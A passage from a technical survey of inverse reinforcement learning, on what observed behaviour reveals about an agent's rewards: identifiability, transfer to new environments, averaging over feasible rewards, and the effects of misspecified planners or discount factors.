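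Suppose the only feature is whether an action takes the agent through a door, which equals 1 for crossing and returning and 0 for staying and using the device. The two rooms are then symmetric, so the agent must cross from A at the same rate as it returns from B. If a demonstrator crosses on 10% of its visits to A and returns on 50% of its visits to B, the assumption is false.

If the model has a second feature, for using the device, then with λ = 1 the behaviour in the two rooms gives weights of −1.66 for going through a door and −1.12 for using the device. In room C, "rest" has neither feature, so its reward is 0. "Leave" takes the agent through a door, so its reward is −1.66. Combined with the known value of room A, these rewards let the observer predict that an agent placed in C would leave on 15% of its choices, even though no route reaches C. But two weights can match any pair of choice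 probabilities in A and B, so behaviour in those rooms cannot refute the two-feature model, although it could have refuted the model with one feature.

The prediction also depends on whether the observer included the right features. Suppose the lights are on in A and B and off in C, and the agent cares about light. A weight on light adds the same number to every reward in A and B, so it doesn't affect the agent's behaviour there. But in C, the agent leaves on 62% of its choices if the weight is 3 and on 1% if it is −3. The record provides no evidence for one weight over the other.

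Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour identify exactly which weights an observer can infer from a soft-optimal agent's behaviour. They use the *advantage* of a feature, which is the change in the expected total of that feature from then on if the agent takes a particular action instead of choosing one according to its policy. The observer learns nothing about a combination of weights if the corresponding combination of features has zero advantage at every state and action along the agent's path. Light has zero advantage in A and B because every path is equally well lit. The weather varies, but it also has zero advantage because the agent cannot change it. The data can determine a feature's weight only if the agent's choices affect how much of that feature it receives.

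The curvature of the fitting objective, its Hessian, summarises this information in a matrix:

H = (1/λ) Σ E[A_t A_tᵀ],

where A_t is the column of feature advantages at step t and the sum runs over the steps. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the directions in which the objective is flat are the same whatever the agent's weights are. A researcher who knows the environment and the features can therefore find the undetermined weights before collecting any demonstrations.

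If H has positive curvature in every direction, the high-probability bound on the squared error, measured on the scale of H, is of order d*/n for n trajectories, plus a term that shrinks as 1/n². In a deterministic environment where the model is correct, d* is λ times the number of weights. The amount of data the observer needs then grows with the number of features, and a world with a million states may require no more data than a world with ten. No estimator can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors, even if it starts with a close guess at the weights.

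The scale of H hides some information, as a record of single choices in room A shows. Let the only feature be 1 for crossing and 0 for staying, with λ = 1. If the agent crosses with probability p, then H = p(1 − p).

| How often the agent crosses | Curvature H | Typical error in the weight after 1,000 choices | Squared error times H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.001 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 1.0 | 0.001 |

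The guarantee applies equally to both cases, although the second weight is about ten times less certain. This doesn't affect imitation, because the agent rarely crosses. But if an action in a new room had a feature value of 10, the errors would become 1.1 in the first case and 10 in the second.

Their results also hold if no weights reproduce the demonstrator exactly. The fitted policy then comes nearly as close to the demonstrator as the best available weights allow. But they measure closeness by comparing probability distributions over trajectories, and no trajectory enters room C. Suppose C contains a piano that no feature describes, and resting there earns an extra reward of 10. By the null-set theorem, this reward does not change the distribution of trajectories in the observed environment. The two-feature model would still fit perfectly, and the observer would still predict that the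 agent leaves C 15% of the time, although it would almost never leave.

A good fit in A and B therefore supports the weights only for situations that the agent could bring about there. Testing on held-out trajectories would not help, because they come from the same rooms. Adding a feature for the piano would make this limit explicit, since the data would not determine the feature's weight and the observer would have no prediction for C.

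### Rewards that change rarely or share a few features

Rewards that may differ at every step are even harder to infer, because the observer can choose a value function for each step. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) narrows the choice with two assumptions about the rewards of soft-optimal agents with a deadline. One is that the reward changes only a few times. The other is that the rewards at all steps are weighted sums of a few features, which the observer doesn't need to know in advance.

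Under the first assumption, the algorithm searches for the reward with the fewest changes that still produces the policy. It starts from the deadline and finds the longest final stretch of time that one constant reward can explain, then does the same for the stretch before, and continues back to the start. This provably gives the smallest possible number of changes, in time polynomial in the size of the problem. The true reward may have changed more often than necessary to produce the policy, so the algorithm may not find it. Unless the environment meets conditions like those of Theorem 4, several constant rewards may also fit within each stretch, and the algorithm picks one of them.

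For the second assumption, they arrange the rewards in a matrix with a row for each state-action pair and a column for each step. If a few features generate all the rewards, the matrix has low rank, meaning its columns are combinations of a few basic ones. Minimising the rank is computationally hard, so they minimise the nuclear norm (the sum of the matrix's singular values), a standard convex substitute.

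Shehab and colleagues tested the first method on a grid of 25 squares with a deadline of 50 steps and a reward that changed five times. The algorithm found all five changes at the right times, both when given the exact policy and when the policy was estimated from 8 million trajectories. With 1 million trajectories it found 3.5 changes on average, and with 200,000 it found 1.1. The method accepts any reward that fits within the margin of error, and less data widens that margin, so a history with fewer changes can fit. An observer with little data could easily mistake changing preferences for stable ones.

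The method needs so much data because the agent rarely takes some actions. At the confidence level in this experiment, the error bound for an action the agent takes 1% of the time becomes finite only after about 50,000 visits to the same square at the same step.

In a second experiment, the agent valued two squares, its home and a source of water, with weights that drifted over time. The low-rank method recovered both features and their changing weights. Because many sets of features generate the same rewards, the researchers aligned the recovered features with the true ones before comparing them. This would be impossible with a real demonstrator, whose true features are unknown.

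They also tested transfer by inferring rewards from the exact policy in the open grid and computing the best policies for those rewards in two altered grids, one with barriers and one with "sticky" squares that hold the agent in place 80% of the time. The table gives the log-likelihood that each policy assigns to the behaviour of an agent with the true reward, so numbers closer to zero are better. For comparison, the table includes a method for animal behaviour by Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022) and maximum-entropy IRL with a constant reward.

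| Source of the policy | Grid with barriers | Grid with sticky squares |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Low-rank reward | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Old policy, unchanged | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| Ashwood, Jha and Pillow's method | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | −1.324 | −1.328 |

The low-rank reward closed 94% of the gap between the old policy and the best one in the grid with barriers, and 73% in the sticky grid. In three of the four comparisons, the rewards inferred by the other two methods transferred less well than plain imitation, in which an agent ignored the changes and kept its old policy. Both methods correctly assumed that the reward depended only on the state, and maximum-entropy IRL also had the correct features. But maximum-entropy IRL wrongly assumed that the reward never changed, and its correct assumption about states did not make up for this error.

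This experiment does not test predictions about unvisited states. The altered grids contain the original grid's 25 squares, and the observer knew what the agent would do in every square at every step. The low-rank assumption can help estimate the reward of a square that the agent visits only at certain times, because the pattern across the other squares indicates how that reward probably changed. If the agent never visits a square and no route leads to it, the observer has no data for that square's rows of the matrix. Setting those rows to zero never increases the nuclear norm, so the method can report a reward of zero there whatever the true reward is.

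Behaviour cannot strictly refute either assumption, since a reward that changes at every step can explain any policy. But if the algorithm needs 40 changes to explain 50 steps, the observer has good reason to doubt that the agent's preferences are stable. The number of changes provides no such evidence for a square the agent never visits, because it is always zero there.

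## Predicting behaviour from a set of possible rewards

An observer who cannot justify any of these assumptions has to work with the whole feasible set. The observer can still predict behaviour in a new situation if every reward in the set leads to the same behaviour there. For example, no record of the soft-optimal agent in the original two rooms can distinguish the equal-rooms reward from the valuable-room-B reward, but the two rewards lead to different behaviour in only some new situations.

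### What the data leave open and what a use requires

Skalse and colleagues treat both the data and the prediction as functions of the reward. A data source is a function f that turns a reward into something observable, such as a soft-optimal policy. A use is a function g that turns a reward into whatever the observer wants to know, such as the best policy in some environment. Unlimited data reveal f(R) for the true reward R, but cannot separate R from any other reward with the same f. The data are sufficient for the use if, for every pair of rewards,

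f(R1) = f(R2) implies g(R1) = g(R2).

Skalse (2025) shows in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a soft-optimal policy is enough to rank all policies by their expected total reward in the original environment, because potential shaping changes every policy's total by the same amount. An exactly optimal policy is enough only if the environment has one state and two actions. Otherwise, it shows which policy comes first but little about the order of the rest.

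Observing an optimal policy is enough for the easier task of finding all the optimal policies, provided the demonstrator takes each optimal action some of the time. Without that condition, the zero reward fits the demonstrations, and an agent trained on it could do anything.

Some other kinds of data narrow down the reward more than behaviour does. Suppose a person compares short stretches of behaviour and picks the better one with a probability that rises with the difference in total reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that such comparisons reveal the reward of every possible step, because the person can compare a single step with an empty stretch worth zero. If the odds of picking one stretch are the exponential of the difference, someone with the equal-rooms reward picks one use of the device over the empty stretch 33% of the time, while someone with the valuable-room-B reward does so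 79% of the time. If the person made no errors, the comparisons would reveal only which stretch is better, not by how much.

The guarantees for soft-optimal behaviour hold only while the environment stays the same. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when rewards may depend on the next state, the old behaviour doesn't constrain an action's expected reward in the new environment in any state where that action's transition probabilities have changed. For any number, some reward function fits the old behaviour perfectly and gives the action exactly that expected reward.

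In the earlier example of a door that opens half the time, the old behaviour fixes only the average of x, the reward for getting through, and y, the reward for bumping into the closed door. If that average is 0, then y = −x. If the door then starts opening 60% of the time, the expected reward for trying it becomes 0.6x − 0.4x = 0.2x, which could be any number because x could be any number.

The result holds however small the change is, but smaller changes require more extreme rewards. To make the expected reward 100, x has to be 500 when the door opens 60% of the time and 5,000 when it opens 51% of the time. An observer who can cap the rewards therefore keeps some protection against small changes. Skalse's thesis states the result more starkly, using a distance between rewards that is 0 when they rank all policies the same way and at most 1. If even one transition probability changes slightly,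 the feasible set contains rewards that are almost 1 apart. But this distance is calculated after rescaling the rewards to a common size, so it does not show how extreme they had to be.

Skalse and colleagues note in an appendix that this kind of freedom disappears if the reward depends only on the current state and action. For a soft-optimal agent with a known λ, potential shaping is then the only ambiguity left in the states the agent can reach. Whether shaping affects the predicted behaviour depends on what changes between the original setting and the new one.

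### Changes that every fitting reward predicts alike

Economists have studied which predictions about changed conditions, or counterfactuals, they can identify from data even when they cannot identify the payoffs. According to *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), Myrto Kalouptsidi, Paul Scott and Eduardo Souza-Rodrigues developed a framework that covers almost every counterfactual in applied work on single agents. For example, economists can identify how an agent would respond to a known addition to its payoffs, such as a subsidy.

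Two rewards that fit the same soft-optimal behaviour differ by potential shaping. Adding the same subsidy to both leaves their difference unchanged. The transition probabilities and the discount factor also stay the same, so that difference still has no effect on behaviour.

The table gives the behaviour predicted from each of the two rewards under several changes. Each cell shows how often the agent crosses when in A and how often it chooses "return" when in B.

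| Change | Equal rooms | Valuable room B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10%, 50% | 10%, 50% |
| Bonus of 2 for each crossing | 39%, 56% | 39%, 56% |
| Penalty for crossing halved | 24%, 53% | 42%, 57% |
| "Return" and "use" swap effects | 10%, 50% | 25%, 99% |
| Agent ignores the future (γ = 0) | 10%, 50% | 1.5%, 88% |

The observer can predict the effect of the bonus without knowing which reward is right, but can't predict the effect of halving the penalty. Both changes affect only the reward for crossing. However, half of the penalty is 1.15 under the first reward and 2.15 under the second, so the observer does not know how large the second change is. Similarly, a government that has estimated drivers' preferences in this way could predict their response to a fixed road charge, but not to a measure that halves the unpleasantness of a trip.

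The last two rows change how the agent's actions affect its future, or how heavily it weights future rewards, so its behaviour starts to depend on the unidentified value of being in B. Skalse argues that data unchanged by potential shaping cannot guarantee correct predictions under a new discount factor either, and the last row is an example.

The prediction about a subsidy can fail when several agents respond to one another. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* reports that Kalouptsidi and her colleagues found that data identify the effect of additive payoff changes on a single agent, but not in dynamic games. Suppose a second agent chooses each time whether to open the door between the rooms. A bonus for crossing may lead the second agent to open the door more or less often. That would change the first agent's transition probabilities, so predicting its behaviour would depend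 on the unidentified part of its reward.

Even the identified predictions depend on the assumed model of behaviour. *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* (2019) points out that researchers use an assumption about the agent's random shocks twice, first to estimate the payoffs and then to solve for behaviour under the new conditions.

### A bound when the rewards disagree

Rewards that imply different exact behaviour can still imply the same direction of change. Kalouptsidi and colleagues also developed a general method for computing the range of counterfactual outcomes that a set of payoffs allows. In the two-room example, we can work out the bounds of this range by hand.

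Let k be the unknown extra value of being in B rather than A in the original environment. It is 0 for the equal-rooms reward and 4 for the valuable-room-B reward, but any other number also fits the behaviour. After removing the shaping, the swap has the same effect on the agent as adding k/2 to the reward for "return" and subtracting k/2 from the reward for "use". The agent used to choose each action half the time, so if it kept doing that, the gains and losses would cancel on average. It can do better by favouring the action whose reward increased.

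The swap therefore makes entering B at least as attractive as before, whether k is positive or negative. Every reward in the feasible set predicts that the agent will cross on at least 10% of its visits to A. But in B, the predicted share of "return" can be anything between 0 and 100%, depending on k.

### Why one fitting reward predicts no change

The equal-rooms reward gives the same prediction in every row where only the transition probabilities or the discount factor change. This holds for any reward of the form r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s), which comes from setting the unknown value function to zero.

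This follows from Cao and colleagues' Theorem 1. In any environment, a soft-optimal agent with the reward λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')] follows the policy π. If v is zero in every state, the reward is just λ log π(a|s), which leads to π whatever the transition probabilities and γ are.

For an agent with this reward, rewards and entropy bonuses cancel on average in every state, so no state is better than another. Inferring this reward and planning with it under the same λ gives exactly the same policy as behavioural cloning, but takes more work.

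### Three ways to act on the whole set

Someone building an agent for the new environment may have to choose a policy even when the rewards that fit the observed behaviour have different optimal policies. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) sorts the existing methods into three groups. All three measure a policy's loss under a given reward as the difference between the policy's total reward and the best possible total.

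"Best-case" methods plan with any one reward that fits, and the result is right if that reward is the true one. "Worst-case" methods choose the policy with the smallest maximum loss over all the fitting rewards. "On-average" methods give each fitting reward a weight and minimise the weighted average loss.

The exactly optimal demonstrator that never left A shows how the three can differ. Its behaviour fitted both the costly-door reward, under which each use of the device is worth 10, and the bad-device reward, under which each use is worth −10. Suppose we place an agent in B and must commit it to one of two plans. The table gives the loss from each plan.

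| Plan | Loss if the door was costly | Loss if the device is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Use the device for ever | 0 | 19 |
| Return to A and stay | 20 | 0 |

A best-case method can choose either plan, depending on which reward its solver found. A worst-case method chooses the device because 19 is less than 20, and a method that averages with equal weights also chooses it because 9.5 is less than 10. If the penalty per use under the bad-device reward were 1,000 instead of 10, the demonstrator would still stay in A, but the worst-case and averaging methods would both choose to return.

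The answer therefore depends on how extreme a reward the observer will consider. With no limit, the worst-case loss can be infinite for every policy, so worst-case methods have to bound the rewards. Lazzati and Metelli also note that the worst-case problem is generally hard to solve computationally. They favour averaging as a compromise when the observer has no further data or knowledge of the domain.

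An average over possible rewards depends on how they are weighted. A common choice that looks neutral is to give equal weight to every table of rewards with entries between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this can make some policies more likely than others before anyone has observed the agent. In the two rooms with γ = 0.5, a reward drawn this way makes "stay in A, use in B" the optimal policy about 14% of the time, and each of the other three deterministic policies about 29% of the time. "Stay in A, use in B" keeps the agent in whichever room it starts in, so it is optimal only if the agent should stay even when it starts in the worse room, and few rewards meet that condition.

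### What the average reward looks like

Lazzati and Metelli remove this bias by limiting the agent's values and advantages instead of its rewards. They adjust the limit on values for each policy an optimal agent could have, and give equal weight to every reward within the limits. This makes every deterministic policy equally likely in the observed environment, but not necessarily in the new one.

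They also prove a fact that makes averaging simple. The total reward of a policy is a weighted sum of the individual rewards, so its average over a set of rewards equals its total under the average reward. Minimising the average loss thus amounts to planning with a single reward, the centroid of the set. For an exactly optimal demonstrator that plays one action in each state it visits, the centroid is, after rescaling,

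- 1 for the demonstrated action in a visited state
- 0 for every untaken action in a visited state
- 1/|A| for every action in an unvisited state, where |A| is the number of actions.

We can recover these numbers from the formula r(s,a) = V(s) − γE[V(s')] − ζ(s,a). The limits on V are symmetric around zero, so both V terms average to zero. The demonstrated action has ζ = 0. For an untaken action, ζ is uniformly distributed between 0 and some limit c, so it averages c/2. The average reward is therefore 0 for the demonstrated action and −c/2 for an untaken one, which rescale to 1 and 0. In an unvisited state, each action is equally likely to be the best one, so it gets 1 in a fraction 1/|A| of the cases and 0 in the rest.

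For a soft-optimal demonstrator that visits every state, V again averages to zero, so the average of all the fitting rewards is λ log π(a|s). In the two rooms, this is the equal-rooms reward. Fu, Luo and Levine had considered λ log π(a|s) as a reward years earlier and found that it could lead to errors in new environments, so they added the assumption that rewards depend only on the state. Lazzati and Metelli justify using the reward when no such assumption is available.

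The centroid for an optimal demonstrator is also easy to estimate, because it depends only on which states the demonstrator visits and what it does there. Suppose the demonstrator visits 100 states, and each appears in at least 1% of trajectories. By Lazzati and Metelli's bound, about 760 sufficiently long trajectories are enough to obtain the centroid exactly with 95% confidence. Knowing this average exactly doesn't bring the observer any closer to knowing the demonstrator's own reward.

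### Why averaging mostly replays the demonstrator

If an optimal demonstrator visited every state, an agent that plans with the centroid can collect a reward of 1 at every step by copying the demonstrator. No other plan can do better, no matter how the transition probabilities change. The agent therefore copies the demonstrated actions even if they now have completely different effects.

When some states are unvisited, the agent also has a reason to seek out the visited ones. Suppose the observer has seen the optimal demonstrator only in room A, and we place the agent in B. The centroid is 1 for staying in A, 0 for crossing to B, and 0.5 for each action in B. Returning to A and staying there gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5, while using the device in B forever gives 1. The agent returns because it knows which action the demonstrator preferred in A and would have to guess in B. The demonstrations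 provide no evidence that the demonstrator would also have returned.

Lazzati and Metelli illustrate this tendency on a 10-by-10 grid where the agent can move in four directions or stay put. In the new environment, the moves are reversed, so "left" moves the agent right. Some versions also forbid certain squares. In one simulation, the demonstrator has a discount factor of 0.7 and moves right for a few steps, then stops. The researchers planned with the centroid in the reversed grid, using discount factors of 0.7 and 0.95. They compared the resulting policies with one designed to match the demonstrator's frequencies of states and actions as closely as the new grid allows.

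Under both policies, the agent tried to repeat the demonstrator's actions in the squares where the demonstrator had taken them. The main difference was that the matching policy gave more weight to squares the demonstrator had visited more often, while the centroid treated all visited squares alike. A second set of simulations, with a demonstrator that chose its actions at random with fixed probabilities, gave similar results. The simulations show what kind of behaviour the method produces, but they don't test whether the agent does what the demonstrator would have wanted, because they compare the agent's behaviour with the demonstrator's and not with a true reward.

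The discount factor can change how the agent replays the demonstration. Suppose the demonstrator walked three squares to the right and stopped, and the new agent starts on the same first square, away from the edge of the reversed grid. With γ = 0.7, the best plan under the centroid is to press "right", which moves the agent off the path, then step back and repeat this forever. With γ = 0.95, the best plan is to press "left" three times, reach the final square and stay there. If the demonstrator wanted to reach that square, only the agent with γ = 0.95 succeeds.

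Averaging over soft-optimal rewards has a similar side effect. Lazzati and Metelli plan optimally for the reward λ log π, without entropy bonuses, so states are no longer equally good. In the two rooms, the highest reward is −0.105 in A and −0.693 in B, because the demonstrator's choices were more predictable in A. An agent placed in B after the swap therefore chooses "use", which now leads to A. If the true reward is the one that makes room B valuable, this plan gives a total of 1.2, while always choosing "return" would give 6.6.

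### Unfamiliar terrain and cautious planning

The average does not show how much the rewards that fit the data differ. A planner that accounts for these differences can avoid situations where the data barely constrain the reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) was an early test of this idea on small simulated grids.

Their observer is an agent that starts from a reward written by a designer, not from demonstrations. They call this reward a proxy because the designer may have left something out. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a proxy the better the behaviour it produces in the training environment, judged by the true reward. The agent uses this assumption to work backwards from the proxy to a probability distribution over true rewards. In one of their approximations, which makes the link to IRL explicit, the agent works out how it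 would behave in training under the proxy, then runs maximum-entropy IRL on that behaviour as if it were a set of demonstrations.

The test environment, Lavaland, is a grid in which a robot should reach a target quickly, keep off the grass and avoid lava. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map is 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. Since the training map contains no lava, every reward weight on lava leads to the same training behaviour. The agent's distribution for that weight stays as wide as it was at the start, while its distributions for the dirt and grass weights narrow.

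The agent then samples possible rewards from the distribution and plans for the worst of them at each step. The rewards must be measured from a common reference point, because otherwise the choice of zero would affect which one looks worst. In a preliminary comparison, the best reference point was the average of the features the agent would have met in training.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran four versions of the experiment. In the first, the robot has a separate indicator for each terrain, including lava. In the second, it has two sensors that agree in training, but at test time one reads lava as grass and the other reads it as the target. The other two versions are harder, because the robot has no indicator for lava and sees only 50 numbers per square, drawn from a distribution that depends on the terrain. The designer intends rewards of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for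 grass. In the third version, the designer fits a linear reward to 1,000 examples of these three terrains. In the fourth, the designer first trains a classifier that labels every square as one of the three.

The robot entered lava in a smaller share of runs with the cautious planner than with a planner that treated the proxy as the true reward, including in the versions without a lava indicator. The classifier version was much harder for both planners because the classifier has no label for lava and is quite likely to label at least one lava square as a target.

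Averaging the possible rewards would not have given this protection. If the possible weights on lava are symmetric around zero, their average is 0, which lies between the values for dirt and grass. An agent planning with the average reward would rather cross lava than grass.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of this caution. The robot avoids lava because lava is unfamiliar, so it would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. The method also suits maps where a familiar route usually exists, such as those where only 5% of the squares are new. The researchers expected the agent to need to ask the designer further questions, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) build on their approach.

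Planning for the worst reward also differs from minimising the largest loss. In the earlier example, the agent in room B cannot tell whether the door carries a penalty or the device is bad. At its worst, using the device gives −10 each time, while returning to A gives −1 once, so an agent that plans for the worst reward returns. The method that minimises the largest loss chose the device, because it also counted the 20 that the agent would give up by leaving.

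## When the agent does not optimise as assumed

Every method in the previous section starts from a set of rewards that fit the observed behaviour, and the observer computes that set by assuming a rule for how the demonstrator chooses. Real people forget, plan badly and misjudge odds. Skalse and Abate (2022) say in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that human behaviour differs observably from data generated from the standard models. If the assumed rule is wrong, the true reward may not be in the set.

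### When the planning rule is unknown too

An observer could try to infer the rule along with the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model the demonstrator as a reward and a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the demonstrator's rationality, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward fit the behaviour if the planner turns that reward into the observed policy. They assume the observer knows the environment and the whole policy, so a longer record of behaviour would add no information.

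Their first theorem is that every reward is compatible with every policy. The one-line proof is that, for any observed policy, some planner ignores its reward and always produces that policy. The table gives three of the planner-reward pairs that fit a demonstrator in the two rooms who stays when in A and returns when in B.

| Planner | stay | cross | return | use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
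| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Always stays and returns, whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two planners look only one step ahead, but the same rewards also work for a perfect maximiser and a perfect minimiser of the discounted total. Someone trying to help the demonstrator would leave it in A if they believed the first row. If they believed the second, they would conclude that the demonstrator always makes the worst possible choice, and would push it into B to use the device.

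Observing the demonstrator in a second environment helped distinguish between candidate rewards for a soft-optimal agent, but it cannot distinguish between these two rows. A planner that minimises the negative of a reward behaves exactly like one that maximises the reward, whatever the transition probabilities. The two planners would therefore still choose the same actions if the door jammed or if "return" and "use" swapped effects.

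### Why simplicity doesn't select the true pair

When many hypotheses fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. In any pair that fits, applying the planner to the reward produces the policy, so the shortest program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The pairs in the table come close to that minimum, since each consists of the policy plus a few instructions, such as "give 1 for whatever the policy does".

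Preferring simplicity also does not determine the sign of the reward. Putting a minus sign in front of both the true planner and the true reward gives a pair that fits the behaviour equally well, with a program that is barely longer.

These results depend on the programming language, because someone could design a language in which the true pair has a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring short expressions for a few basic operations, such as changing a sign or picking the largest number in a list. Counting running time as well as program length still doesn't favour the true pair, because a planner that ignores its reward runs as fast as the policy.

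They also conjecture that the true pair is much more complex than the ones in the table, because an accurate account of a person's biases needs a great deal of numerical detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. The proof about signs does not depend on this conjecture, and it is enough to show that an observer cannot rely on simplicity alone.

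### What each assumption about the planner costs

People guess one another's aims and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions about what humans tend to want and how they tend to err. The two researchers call these assumptions normative because observation alone cannot supply them. An observer needs some assumption of this kind, and researchers have tried several.

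The most common model of imperfect choice is noisy rationality, which includes soft optimality. It assumes that mistakes are rarer when they lose more reward. Suppose a demonstrator forgets on 80% of its visits to room A that the door exists, and so stays. On the other 20% it finds staying and crossing equally good and crosses half the time, so it crosses on 10% of all visits. An observer who assumes soft optimality with temperature λ will conclude that crossing is worse than staying by 2.2λ, although the demonstrator is indifferent.

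The observer could add forgetfulness to the model. Owain Evans and colleagues did something similar for short-sighted planning and for hyperbolic discounting, in which people's preferences between two future rewards can reverse as the rewards get closer. They inferred the biases and the preferences together. But each added bias adds another unknown. If the rate of forgetting could be anything, crossing on 10% of visits also fits a demonstrator that never forgets and dislikes crossing, and one that forgets 85% of the time and prefers to cross whenever it remembers. The observer needs separate evidence about the demonstrator's memory to tell even whether the demonstrator prefers to cross.

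Another approach learns the planner from data, starting from noisy rationality and adjusting it until it fits a systematically irrational agent. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a promising first try, but it relies on the true planner being close to the starting point, so it would never reach the perfect minimiser. A more ambitious proposal treats biases as the best use of limited computing power in the environments where people evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this would be extremely difficult in practice and that it assumes people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

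An observer who can inspect the demonstrator's decision process has a further source of evidence. In an example from their appendix, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want his money and believe, based on the cards, that she is likely to win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and believe, based on his confident manner, that his hand is better. The two rewards are exact opposites, yet both lead her to call. Her decision procedure would distinguish them, because she would estimate the odds from the cards in the first case and from Bob's behaviour in the second. But the observer would have to know which part of the procedure represents the cards and which represents Bob, and no such labels exist for a human brain.

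### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Most researchers keep one of the standard models and accept that it is only roughly right. Skalse and Abate work out when this is safe. In their analysis, all states are reachable, and the observer assumes one model while the demonstrator follows another. The observer has unlimited data and finds a reward that fits it. Skalse and Abate then ask whether this reward has the same best policies as the true one or, as a stricter test, whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

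| Model the observer assumes | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimality | None | None; the ranking is uncertain even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the agent takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong level of randomness |
| Soft optimality | No simple description | A wrong λ |

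The Boltzmann-rational model's tolerance of mistakes is useful in practice. For example, an agent with the original two-room reward, which gives 1 for staying and 0 otherwise, might pick the best action 90% of the time and the other action 10% of the time, however bad the mistake is. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality still infers the best policy correctly, but wrongly concludes that the two mistakes are equally bad. Crossing from A actually loses three times as much as using the device in B.

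Assuming the wrong λ only multiplies the inferred reward by a constant, apart from potential shaping, so it doesn't change the ranking of policies. But it can make predictions about the effect of a bonus wrong. Suppose the true λ is 2 and the observer assumes it is 1. With the equal-rooms reward, the observer predicts that a bonus of 2 for each crossing will raise the crossing rate from 10% to 39%. The rate rises only to 22%, because the agent's true rewards are twice as large as the observer thinks and the bonus is therefore half as large relative to them.

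### Small errors in the discount factor or the transition model

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. When Skalse and Abate first proved this, they required the best policies to match exactly, and presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaced this pass-or-fail test with a distance between rewards, like the one mentioned earlier for changed environments. The distance is 0 when two rewards rank policies the same way, 1 when they rank them in opposite orders, and close to 0.5 for almost all pairs.

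Their theorem about the discount factor has three conditions. Potential shaping with the assumed discount factor must leave the predicted behaviour unchanged, as it does in all three standard models. The agent's actual discount factor must differ from the assumed one, however slightly. In at least one state, the agent's choice of action must affect where it goes next. If these conditions hold and the reward could be any function, there is no distance below 0.5 within which the inferred reward is guaranteed to be of the true one.

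An example adapted from their explanation of the proof shows why. An agent can go to the office directly or by way of a café. Its discount factor is 0.89, but the observer assumes 0.9. Under one reward, the direct route gives 0.5 and every other step gives 0. A second reward also adds 90 for walking to the café and subtracts 100 for walking from there to the office. With a discount factor of 0.9, these two changes cancel, because 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0, so the observer considers the two rewards equivalent. With the agent's own discount factor, they add 1 to the café route, which makes it better than the direct route. An observer who sees the agent go directly to the office may therefore infer a reward under which the agent would do better to go by way of the café.

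If the observer keeps using a discount factor of 0.9 in the same environment, the inferred reward reproduces the direct route, so the error stays hidden. The error shows up when someone plans with the inferred reward and the correct discount factor, or compares that reward with what the agent values.

A wrong transition model has a similar effect if rewards may depend on where the agent lands, because behaviour then reveals only an average, as with the door that opened half the time. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery grid where an agent that tries to go right lands directly right, up-right or down-right, each with probability one third. One possible reward gives 1 for each landing, and another gives −1 for landing directly right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, but on a grid without slipping, the first encourages the agent to go right and the second discourages it. An observer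 who is mistaken about whether the grid is slippery could therefore get the agent's preference backwards.

These are worst-case results, and as with small changes to the environment, a smaller error causes the same harm only if the rewards are more extreme. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, but the restricted set has to contain the true reward. A discount error of 0.01 is not unusually large, since published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

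They prove a similar result for small errors in the observed policy. A soft-optimal agent that slightly prefers one action might choose it 50.1% of the time, and one with the opposite preference 49.9%. Their rewards are as far apart as possible, but an observer would need a very long record to tell the agents apart. In this example, confusing them matters little, because both are almost indifferent between the actions.

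### Bounding how bad the demonstrators are

An observer can assume only a limit on how much reward an agent's mistakes lose, without choosing a model of those mistakes. Kim and colleagues assign a number ε to each of several demonstrators, none of whom has to be optimal. A reward is feasible if, for every demonstrator, the best possible policy would collect at most ε more than that demonstrator did. The observer can find these rewards with a linear programme. Poiani and colleagues had already shown that suboptimal demonstrators narrow the feasible set, but their work also required an optimal demonstrator.

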